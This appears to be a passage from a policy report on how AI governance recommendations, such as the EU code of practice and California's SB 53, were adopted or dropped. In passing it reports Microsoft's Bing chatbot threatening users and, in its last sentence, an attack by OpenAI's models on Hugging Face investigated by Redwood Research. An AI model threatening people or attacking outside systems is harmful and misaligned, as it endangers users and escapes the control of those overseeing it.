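The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves most of the details to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including academics, to lead the four groups that drafted the code. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, civil-society groups and others took part in the consultations. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

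Several of the experts had earlier made related proposals. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on company governance. Both had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the transparency group, was a lead writer of the California report at about the same time.

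| Earlier proposal | Final code |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities and act on the results (Shevlane and colleagues) | Companies assess every model for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Set limits in advance and be ready to pause (METR) | Companies define unacceptable risk and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable |
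| Bring in outside evaluators (Shevlane and colleagues) | Outsiders test models, with exceptions |
| Report serious incidents (Anderljung and colleagues) | Companies send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The link between the earlier papers and the code's approach to testing is documented, because people who wrote those papers helped to draft the code. But the Act already required model evaluations, incident reports and good cybersecurity, so the code would have covered these subjects whoever wrote it. The experts mainly influenced how demanding the details became. The most notable detail is the condition that a company may go ahead with a model only if its risk is acceptable, because none of the three American state laws contains anything like it. Each company, however, writes its own definition of acceptable risk.

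The code became narrower as it was drafted. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that companies had to assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, it was on a list of risks that they should merely consider. The requirements for external scrutiny also shrank. Under the third draft, companies had to obtain independent assessments of a model's overall risks before release, whereas the final code requires independent tests of the model itself. A company can skip these tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception may matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are so scarce.

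By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Because signing is voluntary, this report counts it as a formal commitment. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

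### Whether the state laws will last

None of the three American laws had been repealed by December 2026, but only California's was in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law does not require developers to have a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028, so opponents have until then to stop the first compulsory audit.

The federal government is the main threat to state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and putting some states' federal funding at risk. Illinois later passed its law despite strong opposition from the administration, as Levi and colleagues note. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so an override would need an Act of Congress or a court ruling.

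The California and Illinois laws both allow federal rules to substitute for state ones. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if it is at least as strict. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. These clauses cover federal rules that exist alongside state ones, but they could not protect the Illinois audit requirement from a federal law that expressly overrode it.

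Some of the laws' supporters also want a single national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI regards matching state laws as the basis for one, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If Congress copied only what the three states' laws have in common, it would require published frameworks and incident reports but not audits. Kudon complained in the Illinois committee that the audit clause broke with the idea of three states following the same framework, and opponents of audits could make the same argument in Congress.

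### Choosing the advisers

A sceptic could argue that officials choose experts whose advice they already want, so none of this shows that experts influenced them. Newsom picked the leaders of the California group, and one of them, Li, had publicly criticised SB 1047 weeks before Newsom vetoed it. If he wanted a milder law, he could expect Li to help make the case for one. The report's principles were also general enough to support many different bills.

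The group was less one-sided than this suggests. The outside reviewers of its draft included Bengio and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, both public supporters of SB 1047. More importantly, the report contained inconvenient advice. It led to an audit clause that industry opposed, which legislators cut after seven weeks. They also narrowed the whistleblower protections and ignored the warning about company size. If Newsom had simply ordered the conclusions he wanted, legislators would have had less to remove.

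Those cuts support a different version of the objection, that the selection happens after the advice is given. California kept the recommendations that matched what leading companies already did and dropped most of those that would have let outsiders check on the companies. The report influenced the law within limits that politicians and lobbyists set.

The European Commission's choice of drafters is open to the same suspicion, since Bengio and Anderljung had both argued for binding rules on advanced AI before the Commission appointed them. But the EU had already passed such rules by then. The Commission needed people who could work out how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and many of the researchers who had thought about such tests wanted governments to require them.

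## What separates the recommendations that were acted on from those that were not

California's legislators followed their experts' advice on publishing safety frameworks but dropped most of the advice on outside checks. Adopters have made similar choices in many cases since 2015. Comparing these cases can show what the successful requests had in common, but not prove why they succeeded. One difference between the cases is how each proposal reached the organisation that acted on it.

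### Five routes into practice

| Route | Clear example | What tended to get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Others copy a ready-made form or test | Model cards on Hugging Face | The awkward sections, such as a model's limitations |
| An author joins the adopter | Kyle Fish's welfare work at Anthropic | Reach beyond that one organisation |
| A government commissions a report | The California experts' report and SB 53 | Checks by outsiders |
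| A law makes a voluntary practice compulsory | Safety frameworks under SB 53 | Any standard higher than companies' own |
| A crisis creates demand for a waiting proposal | Britain's AI testing institute after ChatGPT | Parts unrelated to the crisis, such as monitoring ordinary AI products |

Copying is quick because the adopter doesn't have to consult the researchers or draft much itself. Legislators can even copy a bill that failed. Much of Illinois's audit clause uses the wording of the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. But wording is just as easy to copy when it has little substance.

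Authors who join an organization that could adopt their recommendations can explain what they meant and argue for it there. These moves are usually public and easy to document, so their effect may be overestimated. Employers also tend to hire people they already agree with, and might have adopted the recommendations anyway. Two of the researchers who proposed the windfall clause later worked at OpenAI, but the company is not known to have signed one.

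A commissioned report has an advantage because the government asked for the advice, although it also chose the advisers. A law that requires an existing practice meets less resistance because the leading companies already comply. For the same reason, it affects those companies least and has more effect on others, including those that promised a framework and missed the deadline.

A proposal can be adopted through several of these routes. Safety frameworks began as METR's template, which companies copied. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the template, then joined Anthropic, and legislators later made frameworks compulsory.

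### Policy windows

John Kingdon's model of policymaking helps explain the crisis route. He described three mostly separate streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have been refining, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, often briefly. People with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can then present it as the solution.

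Britain in 2023 fits this description well. ChatGPT supplied the problem, public testing of AI was one of the proposals in circulation, and Matt Clifford, who had commented on a draft of Whittlestone and Clark's paper, helped design the government's taskforce. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) also found that Britain changed how it governed AI in response to a perceived crisis. On this view, it can be worth publishing a proposal that nobody wants yet. For example, civil-rights groups had spent two years asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to governments when the protests of June 2020 made companies receptive.

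Policy windows can also open on a schedule. The EU was already negotiating a law with a list of banned practices when the European Parliament voted to add emotion recognition to the list. Policy windows do not favour safety proposals in particular. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) uses Kingdon's framework to argue that ChatGPT's release further concentrated power in large technology companies.

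Kingdon's theory explains the timing of decisions better than their content. It is also hard to test, because in hindsight one can find a suitable event before almost any decision. Cases where a suitable event led to no decision are more revealing. The letter calling for a six-month pause appeared only four months after ChatGPT, but no government imposed one. Kingdon could reply that the political stream was missing. That may be true, but the theory is difficult to refute if every such case can be explained this way.

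### Fifteen recommendations compared

The table contrasts ten recommendations that at least one organisation turned into regular practice or a compulsory rule, often in a weaker form, with five that have not got that far. Three of the columns need explaining:

- Cost is the burden on the organisation that makes the decision. Banning someone else's product is therefore cheap for a legislature.
- Insiders means that at least one author already worked for an organisation the recommendation addressed.
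- Evidence is how well researchers had shown that the problem existed. Hardly anyone had tested the proposed remedy.

| Recommendation | Named actor | Ready-made text or test | Cost | Fits existing procedures | Insiders | Outside event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adopted* | | | | | | | |
| Model cards (2018) | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| Impact statements in papers (2018) | Yes | No | Low | Yes | No | No | Weak |
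| Impact assessments by public agencies (2018) | Yes | Partly | Low | Yes | No | No | Some |
| Smaller accuracy gaps in face analysis (2018) | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| No sales of face recognition to police (2019) | Yes | No | Low | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Ban on emotion recognition (2019) | Yes | No | Low | Yes | No | No | Strong |
| Bias and safety bounties (2020) | Yes | Partly | Low | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
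| Government monitoring of AI (2021) | Yes | No | Medium | No | No | Yes | Some |
| Company safety frameworks (2023) | Yes | Yes | Low | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| A person responsible for AI welfare (2024) | Yes | Partly | Low | No | Yes | No | Weak |
| *Not adopted* | | | | | | | |
| Windfall clause (2019) | Yes | Partly | Low | No | No | No | Weak |
| Six-month pause (2023) | Yes | No | High | No | No | Yes | Weak |
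| A third of AI research budgets for safety (2024) | Yes | No | High | No | No | No | Some |
| Safe harbour for outside testers (2024) | Yes | Yes | Medium | Partly | No | No | Some |
| Prohibition of superintelligence (2025) | No | No | High | No | No | Yes | Weak |

Cost and fit with existing procedures best separate the recommendations that were adopted from those that were not. Organisations adopted eight of the nine cheap recommendations, two of the three medium-cost ones and none of the three expensive ones. They adopted all seven recommendations that fitted an existing procedure, but only three of the seven that did not. Similarly, in the study of US cities, departments were far more likely to improve a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one.

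Neither low cost nor an existing procedure determines whether a recommendation is adopted. Companies ignored the windfall clause, and Amazon at first refused to stop selling face recognition to police, although both requests would have cost them little. Britain created a new institution to test AI models, although it had no existing procedure to extend. Several AI companies already protected security researchers from legal action, but only OpenAI is known to have widened that protection after reading the safe harbour paper.

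Adopting a recommendation can also mean giving up control, not just spending money. A company that publishes a model card or appoints someone to think about AI welfare still decides what happens next. When adopters weakened a request, they often removed the part that would have given someone else a say. Canada left out public comment on its impact assessments, California left out audits, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to stop. Illinois's compulsory audits are the main exception, although developers will choose their own auditors.

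The other factors are weaker guides:

- Ready-made text or test: organisations adopted six of the eight recommendations that had at least part of one, and four of the seven that had none. The safe harbour paper contained draft terms that companies could have copied, and most did not.
- Insiders: all four requests with an insider among the authors succeeded, but so did six of the eleven without one. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, and neither the EU nor the United States has introduced the licences it discussed.
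- Outside event: three of the five requests with a helpful event succeeded, compared with seven of the ten without. The six-month pause had ChatGPT behind it and still failed.
- Evidence: organisations adopted seven of the nine requests with some or strong evidence, and three of the six with weak evidence. Safety frameworks spread from one company to three legal systems even though METR had warned that the science behind the tests was very new.
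- Named actor: this hardly varies, because a text that asks nobody to do anything contains no recommendation. The pause letter addressed every AI laboratory, but none would stop unless the others did. It may matter more whether one organisation can act alone.

Events and insiders may matter most for recommendations that do not fit an existing procedure. Three of these were acted on. The calls for government monitoring and safety frameworks benefited from the alarm that followed ChatGPT, and the AI welfare paper had a co-author at Anthropic.

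### Why the pattern could mislead

Even with only two values each, the seven factors could combine in 128 ways, and the fifteen cases cover at most fifteen of them. In addition, none of the requests that fitted an existing procedure was expensive, so the table cannot show whether cost or fit mattered.

Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who rates how demanding a request is now already knows whether somebody accepted it. Safety frameworks look easy to adopt now partly because Anthropic has shown that a company can rewrite one. A reader in 2023 might have rated METR's proposal as demanding, since it asked companies to be ready to halt development. If it were rated that way, organisations would have adopted one of four demanding requests instead of none of three.

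*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recommended 15 measures and recorded which of them Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States had in place in February 2025. Of the 105 combinations of measure and government, 18 were fully in place. Five of the seven governments had set up an AI institute, which demands little of developers. None fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare a developer's documentation with that of its competitors. These findings, compiled independently of this report, fit the idea that adopters avoid giving outsiders power, but the EU accounts for nine of the 18, so the count partly reflects a single law. The count also predates the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

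The fifteen cases are also not independent. Jack Clark, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung each co-wrote several of the papers, and one product launch influenced most of what governments did in 2023. If that launch had come two years later, several rows of the table might be different.

Finally, some of the evidence about influence comes from organisations that benefit from being seen as influential. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) states that a wide range of initiatives "drew on" its researchers' work, including the EU's code of practice, an international report on AI risks and companies' safety frameworks. The claim about the code is easy to confirm, because Anderljung, a GovAI director, helped to draft it. The claim about companies is much harder to check, because GovAI does not say which companies it advised or what they changed. Former fellows estimated that GovAI's three-month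 programme had increased their future impact by 50 percent on average, which nobody could verify.

Even simple counts can be uncertain. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows that year as 74 in one place and 81 in another. None of this suggests dishonesty, but a report written partly for donors has little reason to list advice that nobody took.

### What two conferences published

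A much larger sample of position papers exists, but it does not cover their effects. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) covers every position paper submitted to the two conferences in 2025 that was publicly accessible and had at least one complete review. There were 191 such papers, 95 from NeurIPS and 96 from ICML, including 78 that reviewers had rejected. Papers that their authors withdrew, or that the conferences rejected without review, were not public.

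The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read each paper three times and classify its main claim each time, then used the majority answer. A second model's classification matched that answer for 85 percent of papers, and that of a person who had not seen the models' answers matched for 81 percent.

| Main claim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The field should adjust an existing practice | 143 | 74.9% |
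| The field should take up a new direction | 33 | 17.3% |
| A description of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| A prediction | 4 | 2.1% |

Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons for this imbalance. A reviewer can check the claim that a particular test is flawed, but has to guess whether a new research direction will prove important. Young researchers also take a career risk if a hiring committee regards their proposal as speculation.

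The model also scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how closely its argument was tied to an artefact, something concrete such as a dataset, a measurement or a proposed experiment. Papers with higher scores did not get better reviews. The correlation was 0.042, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and could easily have arisen by chance. But the two models gave the same artefact score only half the time, and measurement errors tend to hide real relationships. A strong link between artefacts and better reviews is therefore unlikely, but this comparison could have missed a weak one.

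The material that persuades a reviewer may also differ from what helps an adopter. A dataset can prove that a problem exists, but a company's lawyers would get more use from a draft contract clause. If reviewers reward neither, researchers have little reason to do the extra drafting.

Yang and colleagues contrast the 191 papers with well-known work that changed what the field studied, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They argue that the well-known papers usually gave others something new to build on, test or dispute, while many of the 2025 papers criticised things that already existed. But they chose the well-known papers by hand and acknowledge that the selection is not representative. Nobody knows how many forgotten papers had the same features. Most of the well-known papers were not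 position papers, and none would count as proposing a new direction under Yang and colleagues' own classification.

Changing a research agenda is also different from changing what a company or government does. Yang and colleagues want the conferences to invite more papers that set new directions. But adopters seem to prefer requests that fit their existing procedures, so a paper that proposes an adjustment may be more likely to be adopted. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, one of the 191, asks companies to extend their existing practice for reporting security flaws to all AI flaws. However, some problems may be too large for an adjustment to solve.

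### How much evidence to wait for

Researchers also disagree about how much evidence governments should require before acting. In a 2024 article quoted by Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Newsom used similar reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047.

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they think the existing evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company never published a report that would have helped others learn from the failure. Harms that are easy to measure get more study than subtle ones, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine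 times before it exploded in 1986. Technology companies also fund much of the research. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do (for example, by banning a product), from process rules, which govern how developers work (for example, by making them register a model or report incidents). They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They also point out that leading companies have already promised to do some of the most burdensome things on their list, such as risk assessments, in response to developers who may object to the paperwork.

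Critics also faulted the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties may have motivated the article's argument, but they don't prove it wrong.

By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer together. Bommasani's group, now with 20 members, asked for evidence that was both credible and actionable, and disclosed several members' company ties. It acknowledged the tobacco and fossil fuel precedents and wanted governments to speed up evidence production through testing before release, public disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers, most of which are process rules. The two sides still differed on some points, including compute thresholds. The group warned against relying on them entirely, whereas Casper and colleagues defend them for process rules, where the worst result is that some companies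 do unnecessary paperwork.

The two groups could still disagree about who should decide when the evidence is good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI has no established process for reaching scientific agreement on policy questions. Bommasani wants NeurIPS to try one modelled on the UN's climate panel, which reports disagreement when its authors cannot agree. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry. Conflict-of-interest rules might control the industry's influence, but Casper and colleagues regard its influence on research as one of the main reasons to distrust the existing evidence.

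The record since 2018 mostly supports the distinction between procedural and substantive rules. Legislators have required frameworks, reports and documentation despite uncertainty about the largest risks, but they have not adopted a pause or a prohibition of superintelligence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hold back dangerous models, but signed SB 53, which has no such requirement. There was more evidence by then, but SB 53 also demanded less of companies. Europe did pass a substantive rule, its ban on emotion recognition, which had unusually strong scientific support.

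### Who pays for the advice

Some critics think that funding determines whose papers officials hear about, and so whose evidence can influence them. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped start. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and, earlier that year, more than $15 million to RAND.

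Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the 2019 audit of face-analysis programs, feared that this network would draw attention to speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that its support for licensing could protect the largest AI companies from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Congress pays attention to technology so briefly that focusing on one problem displaces others. Critics also pointed to personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in the company, and Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president.

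Open Philanthropy replied that it played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophic risks. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from the Anthropic investment. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs. But according to a 2022 document that Politico found, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, though applicants did not need any particular worldview. Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown because Congress employs too few people who understand the technology. Zwetsloot said congressional offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and hoped such fellowships would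 one day be unnecessary.

Licensing is a useful test of the criticism. In April 2023 a RAND researcher circulated a detailed licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members. Senator Blumenthal, whose office had a Horizon fellow, later proposed a licensing body. Access to officials got the idea considered, but Congress did not create the body.

The critics have a better case in Europe. Britain's institute concentrated on extreme risks from the start and later said it would no longer focus on bias, as Raji would have predicted. GovAI, which Open Philanthropy helps fund, had a vice-chair among the drafters of the EU's code and former fellows in the British government and the EU's AI Office. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, hosted a talk on research arguing that the AI safety community has a lasting voice in debates about AI because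 it has members throughout companies, universities and policy organisations. None of this shows that officials ignored better advice, which would require comparing how they treated similar proposals from researchers with and without such connections.

The criticism has since gained new supporters. Crozier (2026) reported in a Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism, the philanthropic movement close to Open Philanthropy, for promoting "doom". Other critics call those attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

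AI safety funding may also become more dependent on the AI industry. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) depended on the stock-market listings of two companies. That could make it awkward for grantees to recommend measures that would sharply reduce the value of AI companies, such as a long pause. But Coefficient Giving's grants have also paid for scrutiny of the industry. Its grantee Redwood Research investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face.
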